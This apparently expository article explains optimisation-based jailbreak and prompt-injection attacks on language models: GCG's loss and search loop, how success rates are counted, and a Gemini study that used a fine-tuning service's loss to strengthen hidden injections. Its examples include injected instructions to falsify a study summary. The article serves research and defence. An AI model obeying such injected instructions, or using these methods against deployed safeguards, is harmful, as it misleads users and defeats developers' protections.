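# Optimisation-based attacks on language models: how loss signals, restarts and iteration affect success rates

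## What an optimisation-based attack is and how its success is counted

An optimisation-based attack on a language model is an automated search for an input that makes the model produce output its developers tried to prevent. A program changes a piece of text, scores how close the model is to producing the unwanted output, keeps the changes that improve the score, and repeats. Security researchers use these searches to look for weaknesses in models and to test proposed defences.

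A search of this kind can succeed because the number helps the program choose which change to make next, because the program restarts from many points until one turns out well, or because it runs for a very long time. A developer can often hide the number from outsiders, which helps a great deal in the first case but much less in the other two.

Developers protect their models with safeguards, which include training a model to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and limiting the tools it may use. A jailbreak is an input that gets a user content the model was trained to refuse. For example, if a homework service trains its chatbot to explain methods but never to give the final answer to a set exercise, a pupil who finds a wording that gets the answer has found a jailbreak. In a prompt injection, the attacker targets someone else who uses the model, by hiding instructions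 in material the model reads for that person. For example, an email might contain a hidden line telling the assistant that summarises it to end with a pancake recipe. The injection has worked if the summary ends with one. An attacker can use the same search for either purpose by changing the wanted output and where the altered text goes.

*TAO-Attack* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts jailbreaks into three groups: those written by human experts, those written by a second language model, and those built by an optimiser from the target model's gradients or output probabilities. The last two groups overlap, because a language model that repeatedly rewrites a request and receives a score for each version is also optimising, though the score is a cruder signal than gradients or output probabilities.

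### Tokens, probabilities and the loss

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Software picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the calculation again. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the tokens before it.

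The attacker chooses a target string, the output whose probability the search tries to raise. For the pancake injection it might be the first line of the recipe. For jailbreaks, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, used only the opening of a compliant answer. A forbidden request has many possible full answers, so fixing one of them in advance makes little sense, and a model that has started to comply tends to carry on. The loss measures how far the model is from producing the target:

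L(x) = −Σ log p(y_i | x, y_1 … y_(i−1))

Here x is the input, y_i is the i-th token of the target string, and the sum runs over all the target's tokens. The logarithm turns the product of probabilities into a sum, and the minus sign makes the result non-negative. A loss of zero would mean the model is certain to produce the target.

Take a target of three tokens to which the model gives probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Their negative natural logarithms are 1.61, 0.69 and 0.22, and the loss is 2.53. If a change to the input raises the first probability to 0.6 and leaves the others alone, the loss falls to 1.43. In terms of probability, the chance of getting the whole target has tripled, from 8% to 24%. (In a real model one change to the input usually shifts all three probabilities at once.)

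The loss helps an attacker detect progress that is too small to change the model's reply. Suppose the first target token has a probability of 0.2, the first word of a refusal has 0.6, and the software always picks the most likely token. If a change to the prompt raises the target token to 0.3 at the expense of other words, the model still refuses, but the loss drops from 2.53 to 2.12. An attacker who can see the probabilities learns that the change was worth keeping, which the text alone would not show. The loss is still only a stand-in for what the attacker wants, since a model can produce the target opening and then give no harmful answer.

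### The search loop and GCG

Every attack of this type repeats the same cycle, and each pass is called an iteration. The program alters the current text to produce candidates, scores each one, and starts the next iteration from the best. It compares candidates using a signal, which is a loss, a probability, or a verdict from another model acting as judge. A restart abandons the current text and begins the search again from a different starting point. Resampling involves no search, because the attacker sends the same input again and hopes that randomness in the model's replies produces a different answer.

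Proposing changes is harder for text than for images, because an attacker can brighten a pixel slightly but can only swap a token for a different one. Even with ten positions open to change, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows half a million single swaps, and scoring them all in every round would take far too much computation.

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023, is the best-known answer to this problem. It adds a string of tokens to a request and improves that string one token at a time. In each iteration, GCG computes the gradient, which indicates how small changes to the input would change the loss, and uses it to estimate which token swaps at each position are most likely to help. It then runs the model on a random sample of these swaps to get their exact losses, and keeps the candidate with the lowest loss. GCG therefore uses the model's internals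 twice, to shortlist swaps and to score them. Based on the figures that *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) gives for the original set-up, optimising one short string takes about a quarter of a million queries to the model.

### From HotFlip to GCG

Using gradients to choose edits to text predates chatbots. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) attacked a program that sorted news stories by topic. In one story, changing a single letter, from "mood" to "mooP", switched the program's label from world news, with 57% confidence, to science and technology, with 95%. The attack aimed to increase the loss on the correct label, and any wrong label counted as a success. One forward and one backward pass through the model gave an estimate of how every possible letter swap would change the loss, whereas a plain search would have had to run the model once for each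 swap.

In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) lowered the loss on a chosen wrong answer. They also averaged the loss over many inputs, so that one short sequence of tokens would work in front of almost any text. Three words placed before film reviews cut a classifier's accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. In another scenario, close to prompt injection, an attacker edits a web page so that a system answering questions from it gives the attacker's chosen reply. They counted a success only when the reply matched the target exactly, which happened for nearly half of the "who", "when" and "where" questions on the model they had optimised against.

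The same search method can be used for purposes other than attacks. *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) used it to find out what language models know, by searching for tokens that made a model fill in a blank correctly. The search used the gradient to shortlist replacement tokens, re-scored each one exactly and kept the best. On a test of factual recall, the model's first answer was right 43.3% of the time with the optimised prompts, compared with 34.1% with the best earlier single prompts.

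GCG compares candidate replacements across all positions in each round, whereas AutoPrompt picks one position and compares replacements only there. With the same number of model evaluations per round, Zou and colleagues got Vicuna-7B, an open chat model of the time, to produce an exact harmful string in 88% of cases with GCG and 25% with AutoPrompt. On Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat, the rates were 57% and 3%. The result attracted a great deal of follow-up work because earlier researchers had reported that they could not build reliable attacks on chat models by automatic search.

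Those percentages describe models from 2023. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that GCG succeeded against GPT-OSS-20B, a later open model from OpenAI, on 4.0% of requests from AdvBench, the test collection that Zou and colleagues compiled. Part of that drop may come from a smaller search, since Tan and colleagues used fewer rounds and fewer candidates per round to save computing time.

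### What the attacker can see

The searches an attacker can run depend on how much of the model they can access. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. At the highest level, the attacker has the full model, including its weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), and can compute gradients. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has this access. At the middle level, the attacker can send inputs and see the model's scores or probabilities along with the text, but cannot compute gradients. At the lowest level, the attacker sees only the text. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak research, distinguishes only between "white-box" attackers, who have the internals, and "black-box" attackers, who see only the model's responses. This split has no separate category for attackers who see probabilities, although they can still calculate a loss.

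*TROPT* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026), a software framework that gathers many of these methods, groups the search methods into families that roughly match the access to the model they require. Gradient-based methods such as GCG need the weights, as do methods that treat tokens as points in a continuous space, optimise there, and convert the result back to real tokens. Another family needs only the loss of each candidate and changes the text by random edits or by combining candidates, as genetic algorithms do. An attacker who sees only text has to build a signal from the replies, for instance by having a second model grade them. An attacker without the access a method requires can also use transfer, which means optimising the input on a model whose weights are public and then trying it on the closed one.

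### How researchers count success

The phrase "attack success rate" suggests the share of attacks that work. In most papers it means something else. As Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out, researchers usually count goals, meaning the harmful requests in the test set, and what it takes for a goal to count as met varies from paper to paper. Some allow one attempt per request. Others report success at N, the share of requests for which at least one of N attempts works:

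success at N = (requests with at least one success in N attempts) / (all requests tested)

Suppose an attack makes ten attempts on each of two requests, and only one of the twenty attempts succeeds. The success rate per attempt is 5%, but success at 10, the share of requests with at least one success in ten attempts, is 50%. Both figures are accurate, so a paper that reports just one as "the" success rate, without saying how it was counted, leaves the reader to work out which it is.

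Comparing a success rate based on one attempt per request with a rate based on many can make the wrong method look stronger. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a published comparison on Llama 2 13B in which GCG scored 31% and a rival method, which left the requests unchanged and varied the settings for generating replies, scored 89%. GCG got one reply per request, using the last string its search produced, while the rival got 392, from which a scoring model picked the most promising. Extra attempts raise the success rate even if each attempt is no more likely to succeed, so we can't tell from the gap which method is stronger. They suggest that a fairer test would also give GCG 392 attempts, using strings from earlier stages of its search.

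The 2023 GCG paper counts success in more than one way. Against GPT-3.5, the best single optimised string succeeded on 47.4% of requests. The figure was 86.6% when Zou and colleagues tried several strings in turn, including a longer one made by joining three together, and counted a request as met if any of them worked. For Google's PaLM-2, whose replies varied between runs, they checked eight replies and counted a success in any of them. They ran the GPT and Claude models at settings meant to give the same reply every time.

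Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) showed in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that the number of attempts allowed can reverse the ranking of two attacks. On Vicuna, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request had a success rate of 64%, compared with 32% for one that wraps the request in a fictional story. But the rewriting attack was allowed up to 25 replies and the story attack only one. When both were limited to five replies, the story attack succeeded 66% of the time and the rewriting attack 16%. This change also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of replies may not explain the whole reversal.

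Counting successes also requires a way to decide whether a reply is a success. This is trivial when the target is an exact string. For harmful requests, Zou and colleagues asked whether the model had made a reasonable attempt to comply, which could take human judgement. Much of the later work instead used a mechanical rule that counts a reply as a success if it contains none of a list of refusal phrases. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) prints one such list of 29 entries, including "I'm sorry", "I cannot", "Hello!" and "illegal". Under this rule, gibberish counts as a success, and a fully compliant answer counts as a failure if it mentions that something is illegal.

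The method used to judge success can change published figures greatly. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates requests into languages with little training data, and pooled the results for three models. The attack succeeded 96.0% of the time when any reply without a refusal phrase counted as a success, but only 2.7% of the time when a language model graded how specific and convincing each answer was. Of the 50 Vicuna replies they examined, 31 only translated the request back into English. In the same study, GCG's success rate on Llama 2 was 34% by refusal phrases, 4% by a trained classifier and 18% by the grading model. Tan and colleagues found a similar gap on a small Qwen model, with 93.3% by refusal phrases and 62.6% when GPT-4o was the judge.

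A better judge does not remove the problem entirely, because judges make different mistakes on different models. Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected measured rate as

measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where α is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly passes. Imagine two models that an attack truly breaks half the time. On the first, the judge recognises 90% of the successes and wrongly passes 30% of the failures. On the second, those shares are 76% and 16%. The judge is right 80% of the time on both, and yet the first model appears to fall to 60% of attacks and the second to 46%.

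A high success rate is also weak evidence about safety when the test requests are not clearly harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues found that some of the 160 supposedly forbidden requests in another benchmark were ordinary questions, such as how to get good results from a dating app. Models had answered between 31% and 52% of the set without any attack. Of the ten requests about political activities, they judged that only one would clearly break OpenAI's policy if a model answered it.

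*Sockpuppetting* (2026) collects published success rates for GCG on Llama-2-7B with AdvBench requests. They are 88%, 68%, 43%, 33% and 23.7%, and the paper attributes the spread to randomness in the search. Differences in how success is counted probably also contribute. For example, the 88% is Zou and colleagues' result for a single string on the 25 requests they had used to optimise it. When they optimised a separate string for each request, the rate was 56%, close to the 54% that Xu and colleagues report for GCG on a Llama-2-7B chat model.

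Percentages from different papers are therefore rarely comparable, and comparisons within a single experiment deserve more weight. Ben-Tov and Sharif ran fourteen search methods on the same four models and fifteen requests, with the same cap on computation, and ranked them by the lowest loss each reached. HotFlip came last by a wide margin. GCG had an average rank of about 4.5, and a close variant that chooses candidates slightly differently did significantly better, at about 3.

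## What the loss measures and when it fails to track success

Ben-Tov and Sharif ranked search methods by the lowest loss each reached. This shows which methods optimise best, but not which most often get a harmful answer, because the loss is computed only on the chosen target string, while an attacker would accept a harmful reply in almost any words.

Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024), in *AdvPrefix*, write down what an attacker would ideally minimise:

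L_ideal(x) = −log Σ p(y | x), summed over every reply y that a judge would count as harmful

Nobody can compute this sum because there are too many such replies. The usual loss instead uses the total probability of all replies that begin with one particular opening. Some of those replies are harmless, and many harmful replies begin differently.

Suppose one input gives the target opening a probability of 90%, but the model refuses nine times in ten after writing that opening. The loss is 0.11, and the model gives a harmful answer 9% of the time. A second input gives the target opening a probability of 5%, for a loss of 3.00, but leads to harmful answers with other openings 40% of the time. A search guided by the loss would keep the first input and discard the second.

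Attackers accept this mismatch because a judge's yes-or-no verdict has no gradient for a search to follow, whereas the probability of a fixed string does. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) sets out this reason formally.

### Low loss without a harmful answer

Zhu and colleagues tested how often loss and success diverge by running 800 GCG attacks on four open models from Meta and Google and labelling the replies by hand. They counted an attack as successful only if the reply was complete, on topic and realistic, which ruled out a reply that gave gardening advice when asked about planting a bomb. About 90% of the attacks failed on each model. Llama-2 mostly refused outright, while Gemma-2 rarely did so and more often began as the attacker wanted, then stopped short or gave a useless answer.

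Attacks that reached a lower loss met fewer refusals but produced more incomplete and useless answers, so the overall failure rate stayed above 80%. Zhu and colleagues then wrote the target opening directly into the reply, which brings the loss to zero without any search. Refusals disappeared, but the failure rate remained high. A better optimiser could not have fixed this, because the loss cannot go below zero.

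*REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025) also shows a case where GCG raised the probability of the target opening above 60% on a Gemma model, but the model then completed the answer harmlessly. *Jailbreaking as a Reward Misspecification Problem* (2024) finds that the losses of successful and failed attacks overlap considerably. Attacks with a high loss usually failed, but a low loss did not distinguish successful attacks from failed ones.

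### Harmful answers that the loss misses

The loss can also be high when a model complies, if it complies in words the attacker did not choose. Llama-3 rarely starts a reply with the first word of the standard target. When Zhu and colleagues changed the target to match how the model usually starts its replies, GCG reached lower losses and succeeded more often.

Geisler and colleagues followed the first 50 steps of one attack on Llama 3 8B, in which the search was guided by the harmfulness of the replies. The loss on the standard opening fell at first but rose again once the model's most likely reply had become harmful, so a search guided by that loss would have scored the later steps as worse. Some models in their tests refused in the first sentences and then answered anyway.

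The loss can also fail to track success when an attacker optimises one string for many requests and averages the loss over them. *Breadth Beats Depth* (2026) points out that a request still counts towards the average after the attack works on it. The average can therefore fall because the model becomes more certain of openings it was already producing, without any progress on the difficult requests.

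### Why the opening matters

Given these failures, it may seem odd that aiming at an opening works at all. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, trace the reason to safety training, which in their tests changed mainly the first few tokens of a reply. They took 330 harmful requests with harmful answers and compared a chat model with the version from before its safety training. At each position k in the answer they calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ:

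D_k = Σ p_chat(v) · log( p_chat(v) / p_base(v) )

The sum runs over every token v that could come next, given the request and the first k − 1 tokens of the harmful answer. A value of zero means the two models make identical predictions. For both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later, so once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model continued it much as the untrained model would have.

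They also tested the effect of fixing the first words of the reply. The Llama-2 model without safety training gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when its reply was made to start with an apology and "I cannot". The chat model almost never complied by itself, but it produced harmful content 42.1% of the time when given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and 57.0% of the time when given the first 40.

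Qi and colleagues suggest that ordinary training has little chance to teach a model to refuse once it has begun a harmful answer. People who write example replies don't start a harmful answer and then refuse halfway. In reinforcement learning, a model that already refuses immediately rarely produces a harmful opening for the training to penalise. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) adds a mathematical argument that, under certain conditions, training updates stay concentrated on the early tokens.

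If shallow training is the weakness, deeper training should help. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 examples in which a harmful answer switches to a refusal, along with ordinary instructions to preserve its other abilities. GCG's success rate fell from 65.6% to 19.0% on AdvBench and from 36.5% to 18.4% on their own set of requests. After this training, forcing the response to open with five harmful tokens worked 2.8% of the time. The model's score on a test of general helpfulness fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. The much larger fall for forced openings suggests that GCG's strings do more than produce the opening.

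These results seem to conflict with those of Zhu and colleagues, who forced the opening and still saw most attacks fail, but the two experiments forced different text. Qi and colleagues used the beginnings of real harmful answers, while Zhu and colleagues used the standard target, which only agrees to the request and repeats it, and so commits the model to very little. Zhu and colleagues also defined success more strictly, and they suspect that newer models have had deeper safety training.

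Researchers are still working on extending the effect of safety training beyond the opening of a reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a training method that suppresses unsafe text well into the reply. Between tokens 20 and 100, its average suppression score was 9.0, compared with 3.3 for standard training. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current safety training as shallow, and has the model write an assessment before it commits to a decision. As such methods spread, the loss on a reply's opening becomes less useful for predicting whether an attack will succeed.

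### What optimised strings do besides forcing the opening

A string that works on one request can also fail on another, and the loss for the first request doesn't show whether it will. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) used GCG to make 1,200 strings for the small model Gemma2-2B, optimising each for a single request. They then tested the strings on 741 requests. Most worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on between 20% and 60%.

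To find out why some attack strings were stronger than others, researchers looked at attention, the part of a model that carries information from one token to another. When they blocked attention from the string to the few formatting tokens between the user's text and the reply, almost all of 1,000 successful attacks failed. When they repeated the test with a compliant opening already in place, blocking the same path still stopped more than 60% of the attacks for most strings, so the strings did more than get the model to agree. Copying the attention output at the formatting tokens from a successful attack into a failed one made the failed attack work in most of 300 pairs.

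Ben-Tov and colleagues also measured how much of the attention output at the last formatting token came from the string. The GCG strings contributed over 1.5 times as much as other added text, including a handwritten jailbreak. Across 350 strings, this contribution had a rank correlation of 0.55 with the share of requests on which a string worked. This moderate correlation held even when they measured the contribution only on requests that the model refused, so an internal measurement can reveal differences between strings that don't show in the replies.

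The finding also suggested a defence. Weakening the strongest 1% of these attention links cut the success rate of a set of GCG attacks from 60% to 9% on Gemma2 and to 24% on Llama 3.1, and lowered scores on general tests by at most about two points. The test used strings that GCG had found on the unmodified models, so it does not show how well the defence would work against strings optimised with it in place.

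### Changing the objective and keeping the search

The clearest way to measure the cost of a poor objective is to replace it and leave the search alone. Zhu and colleagues did this by giving GCG a different opening to aim for, chosen to suit the model and the request. Geisler and colleagues dropped the idea of a single target and maximised the expected harmfulness of the model's replies:

expected harmfulness = Σ p(y | x) · R(y)

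The sum runs over all possible replies, and R(y) is a judge's score between 0 and 1. If the score is an accurate probability that the reply is harmful, the sum is the chance that the model gives a harmful reply. Geisler and colleagues estimated the sum from a few replies at a time.

| Comparison | Model | GCG with standard opening | GCG with new objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Llama-2 7B | 13.0% | 24.0% |
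| | Llama-3 8B | 12.8% | 54.6% |
| | Llama-3.1 8B | 16.8% | 45.0% |
| | Gemma-2 9B | 11.2% | 42.0% |
| Geisler and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | 32% | 56% |
| | Llama 3 8B | 35% | 73% |
| | Gemma 1.1 7B | 63% | 87% |
| | Vicuna 1.5 7B | 86% | 95% |

The two studies used different requests and judges, so figures are comparable only within a row. The new objective had a higher success rate in every row, and on Llama 3 it at least doubled the rate in both studies. The old figures therefore made these models look more robust than they were.

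Zhu and colleagues also doubled the length of the string, which gives GCG more room to lower the loss. With the standard opening as the target, this barely changed the success rate on the three newer models, and on Gemma-2 the rate fell slightly. With the new openings as the target, the rate rose by 9 to 15 points.

Part of these gains could come from the judges. Zhu and colleagues used the same judge to choose the openings and score the results, although they found similar improvements with three others. In Geisler and colleagues' GCG runs, the same judge guided the search and scored its results, so the search may have exploited that judge's mistakes. They saw no systematic sign of this in a random sample of replies. They also tested a second search method, using different judges to guide and score it, and its success rate rose from 57% to 69% on Llama 3 and from 54% to 84% on Gemma 1.1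 7B. On Llama 2 it rose only from 17% to 22%, so a better objective doesn't always remove the main obstacle.

Geisler and colleagues' method needs more computation per iteration because the model must generate replies for the judge to score. It still beat standard GCG on Llama 3 at most running times. Much of the benefit came from using the new objective to choose between candidates, since it worked well even when the old gradient proposed them.

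The objective matters most when researchers are testing a defence. Geisler and colleagues attacked a version of Llama 3 with circuit breakers, a form of training meant to disrupt harmful answers as the model produces them. The attack succeeded on 23% of requests with the new objective, but standard GCG succeeded on only 2%, which would have made the protection look almost complete. The 50% in their abstract covers only requests on which they had already broken the undefended model, and the search started from the harmful answers they had obtained there. The 4.0% that Tan and colleagues measured for GCG on GPT-OSS-20B may also be low partly because the target suits the model badly.

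### What a stubborn loss says about a defence

Some prompt injection tests define success as producing the target string, which removes most of the mismatch between loss and success. In *SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) gave a model data containing a hidden instruction to print a particular word, and counted the attack as successful if the reply began with that word. Their defence, also called SecAlign, trains a model to prefer the reply to the user's instruction over the reply to the hidden one, whereas an earlier defence, StruQ, only trains the model towards the correct reply. SecAlign therefore directly lowers the probability of the unwanted reply, which is what the attacker's loss measures.

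Chen and colleagues plotted GCG's average loss on Llama3-8B-Instruct during the search. The loss fell quickly to almost zero on the undefended model and on the one defended with StruQ. With SecAlign, the final loss was still higher than StruQ's initial loss.

| Llama3-8B-Instruct | Undefended | StruQ | SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG's average loss at the end | near zero | near zero | high |
| GCG success rate | 84% | 4% | 0% |
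| AdvPrompter success rate | 97% | 45% | 8% |

The StruQ column is puzzling because Chen and colleagues treat the near-zero loss as a successful attack, yet GCG succeeded in only 4% of cases. The scale of the chart may explain this. A loss of 1 can look close to zero beside much larger values, but it means the model gives the target a probability of only 37%, and another reply may be more likely. Even with a target this simple, a falling loss curve doesn't show how often the attack succeeds, so successes still need to be counted.

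GCG's difficulty in lowering the loss against SecAlign is good evidence that the defence made the attack much harder. It is weaker evidence that no working injection exists, because one search can get stuck where another would not. AdvPrompter, an attack that trains a second language model to write the added text, succeeded in 8% of cases on the same SecAlign model that GCG never broke. GCG succeeded in 14% of cases when Chen and colleagues applied SecAlign to an older model, Llama-7B. They state that the defence cannot provide complete security and that attacks they did not test, such as injections spread over several turns of a conversation, may get past it.

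## A test on Gemini that separates loss, restarts and iteration

Chen and colleagues could plot the loss because they had the weights of the models they attacked. Outsiders don't have the weights of commercial models such as Google's Gemini, but in 2024 they could get a number close to Gemini's loss from a Google service for developers. *Fun-tuning* (Labunets, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) used that number to search for prompt injections, then repeated the search with random numbers in its place.

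Comparing a finished attack with no attack does not show how much the loss helped, because a search that follows the loss also tries many variations of a text, and some of those might work by chance. The second run therefore repeats the search with random numbers in place of the loss. If it does nearly as well, the loss contributed little. The search also restarted twice, so its progress over time gives some weaker evidence about the effect of restarts.

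### How a fine-tuning service leaked the loss

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a developer's own examples. A shop might fine-tune a model on its past replies to customers to teach it the shop's tone. Several AI companies sell this as a service. The developer uploads inputs and the desired outputs, and the company trains a private copy of the model, whose weights never leave the company's computers. The service reports a loss during training so the developer can see how well the training is going.

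An attacker can also use that loss and ignore the trained copy. They submit a document with a hidden instruction as the input and the reply they want as the output. If the training barely changes the model, the reported loss reflects how likely the unmodified model is to give that reply.

This gives an attacker the middle level of access that Nasr and colleagues describe, in which the attacker can get a score for any text but no gradients. Companies had already begun to restrict a more direct source of the same information by hiding the token probabilities in ordinary replies or showing only a few of them.

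Google did not publish how it calculated the reported loss, so Labunets and colleagues first checked whether it could guide a search. They compared it with the average log-probabilities that another Google service gave for the same replies. The two measures rose together as replies got longer, but they differed by an amount that depended on the input. This difference hardly matters for long target strings, but with short ones it can mislead the search, because it changes as the search changes the input.

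The researchers tested this on three questions with short, well-known answers, such as what breed the cartoon dog Scooby-Doo is. They made ten variants of each question by adding a random token, then checked whether the variant with the lowest reported loss was also the one for which the model was most confident of the answer. Over 100 repeats per question, the lowest-loss variant was usually among the top few, but not always the best. The reported loss was therefore noisy and less reliable than the exact loss that GCG uses, but clearly better than picking at random.

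### The cases and the control

Labunets and colleagues drew the 40 test cases at random from the 56 prompt-injection examples in Purple Llama CyberSecEval, Meta's collection of security tests. They first excluded examples that hide their instruction in an unusual encoding, because Gemini did not follow those instructions. This exclusion makes all the success rates somewhat higher than they would be on the full collection.

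In each case the model has an ordinary task, such as summarising a web page or working out what a piece of code prints, but the material also contains a human-written instruction to do something else. In one case the user asks for the conclusions of a study that found exercise improves mental health, and the hidden instruction is to report that exercise has no effect. The search left these instructions unchanged and altered only a limited number of tokens around them. The experiment therefore measures how much a search can strengthen an existing injection, and some of the injections already worked without the search.

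An attack counted as a success only if the reply did what the hidden instruction asked without giving the user any sign that something was wrong. Gemini sometimes gave the correct answer and added that a comment in the code told it to say something different, which counted as a failure. GPT-4o judged each reply by answering a question about it. Labunets and colleagues rewrote Meta's questions because the originals produced both false positives and false negatives. In one case, the original question passed a reply that exposed the trick, because the reply mentioned the number the attacker wanted. It failed a reply that obeyed the injection but spelled the number out in words.

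They tested each case in three ways. First, they gave the model the unaltered injection. Second, they ran the attack for 45 iterations, restarting from the original starting text at iterations 15 and 30. This made three searches of 15 iterations each, which differed because the program drew its candidate tokens at random. In every iteration, the program used the reported losses to decide which position to change and which token to put there.

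The third was a random-signal control. The program started from the same text as the attack, made the same number of changes and restarted at the same points, but it received a random number for each candidate instead of a loss, so its choices were not guided towards the target.

The control still had several advantages over the unaltered injections. It surrounded them with extra tokens, and random text can sometimes distract a model. In 15 of the 40 cases the original instruction was ambiguous, so both the attack and the control began with an added phrase that clarified it. The researchers also kept the most successful of the 45 texts that the control produced for each case. Any of these advantages could have contributed to the gap between the unaltered injections and the control. The gap between the control and the attack was meant to reflect only the use of the loss.

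### How much the loss added

| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 1.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered injections | 27.5% | 42.5% |
| Control, with random numbers | 43.8% | 61.3% |
| Attack, with the reported loss | 65.3% | 82.0% |
| Gain without the loss | 16.3 points | 18.8 points |
| Further gain with the loss | 21.5 points | 20.7 points |

Slightly more than half of the total gain on each model came from the loss. On 1.5 Flash, the unaltered injections worked in the equivalent of 11 cases out of 40, the control in 17 or 18, and the attack in 26. (Labunets and colleagues give 63.5% for the attack on Flash at one point, but their results table and a later passage both give 65.3%, so someone probably swapped two digits. With the lower figure, the loss would account for 19.7 points.)

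Labunets and colleagues report that the attack's success rate was 2.4 times that of the unaltered injections on Flash and 1.9 times on 1.0 Pro, which is the attacker's gain from the whole procedure. Compared with the control, the success rate was about 1.5 times as high on Flash and 1.3 times on 1.0 Pro. These smaller figures are closer to the gain a company could prevent by hiding the loss, since an attacker without it could still run something like the control.

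Labunets and colleagues called the control's success rates surprisingly large and suggested that random changes might themselves be an effective attack on Gemini. The phrase added in 15 cases is another possible explanation. If a clearer instruction was enough to make some of those injections work, the control would have had an advantage over the unaltered injections before it made any random changes. The researchers did not report the 15 cases separately, so the two effects can't be separated.

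The differences between the attack and the control are much larger than the published margins of error of 3.5 to 4.2 points. These margins are standard deviations over repeated scoring, so they measure only the variation from a model answering differently each time. They don't include the variation from using another 40 cases or rerunning the same search with different random choices. With only 40 cases, sampling alone could give each percentage a standard error of up to about 8 points. The loss added about 21 points on both models, which supports the result, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because both tests used the same cases.

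The attack and the control ran for the same number of iterations, but the attack took much longer. Each attack needed 90 requests to the fine-tuning service, which took about 10 minutes each for 1.0 Pro and up to 40 minutes each for Flash, so one case took about 15 hours on 1.0 Pro and up to 60 hours on Flash. The control took about 15 minutes on either model because it required no fine-tuning. The experiment shows what the loss adds to each iteration, but not how the two methods would compare if given the same amount of time.

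All the attacks together cost less than $10. Google charged nothing for fine-tuning requests at the time, so the researchers paid only for the replies they used to score the attacks.

In a side experiment, Labunets and colleagues returned to the mismatch between loss and success, using Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model whose loss they could calculate directly. They varied the number of candidates that the search examined in each iteration. More candidates raised the success rate at first, but beyond a certain number, the loss kept falling while the success rate stayed about the same.

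### What the curves suggest about restarts

Labunets and colleagues also plotted the success rate against the number of iterations. On 1.0 Pro, the attack made most of its progress in the first 10 iterations. It improved a little after that, but the restarts at iterations 15 and 30 brought no clear benefit. On 1.5 Flash, the attack's curve rose steeply at the beginning and shortly after each restart. The control's curve was almost flat on 1.0 Pro and rose less sharply than the attack's on 1.5 Flash.

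They concluded that restarts helped against Flash but not against 1.0 Pro. This is a reasonable reading of the curves, but they did not run the attack without restarts, so the experiment did not directly measure what the restarts contributed. An uninterrupted search from iteration 15 to iteration 45 might have gained as much on Flash, or more. Testing this would take a second set of runs with the same loss and 45 iterations but no restarts.

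The counting method also makes restarts look harmless. The researchers kept the best text from any iteration, so a restart could never lose a success the search had already found. The harm from a restart is the loss of any further progress the search might have made from where it was, which the curves can't show.

There are still good reasons to think the restarts had an effect on Flash. An ordinary iteration changes one token, so each text closely resembles the one before it, and a search going in a poor direction may continue that way for a long time. A restart lets it try a different direction. Labunets gave this explanation in an interview excerpted in Creative Collaboration's *Gemini hackers can deliver more potent attacks with a helping hand* (2025). According to the article, most of the gains came in the first five to ten iterations, and the team restarted the search to take advantage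 of that.

The control restarted at the same points as the attack but made smaller gains, which suggests that restarts are more useful when the search then has a signal to follow. If the attack had improved mainly because each restart gave it another lucky chance, the control should have shown similar jumps. This evidence comes from one model and one run of each method, so it can't support a general rule about how often to restart.

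The curve on 1.0 Pro may be flat partly because the first 15 iterations had already broken most of the cases that this method could break, leaving few for later restarts. The attack finished with a success rate of 82%, and many of the remaining failures came from one type of injection that it rarely strengthened.

### The luck in keeping the best iteration

In each iteration, the researchers collected 20 replies to the current text and recorded the share that succeeded. They used the highest share from any iteration as the result for each case, and averaged the results over all 40 cases. Taking the highest share favours lucky scores, because a text that works some of the time will do better in some rounds of 20 than in others.

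Suppose a text works 30% of the time and never changes. In any one round, it has only a 4.8% chance of succeeding in 10 or more of its 20 replies. Over 45 rounds, the chance that this happens at least once is 89%. The expected best score is

expected best score = (1/20) · Σ (1 − F(k)^45)

where the sum runs over k from 0 to 19, and F(k) is the probability that the text succeeds k times or fewer in one round. Raising F(k) to the power of 45 gives the probability that it never does better than k in any round. The inflation depends on how often the text really works:

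| True success rate | Expected best score over 45 rounds |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 18.1% |
| 30% | 53.5% |
| 70% | 90.6% |
| 100% | 100% |

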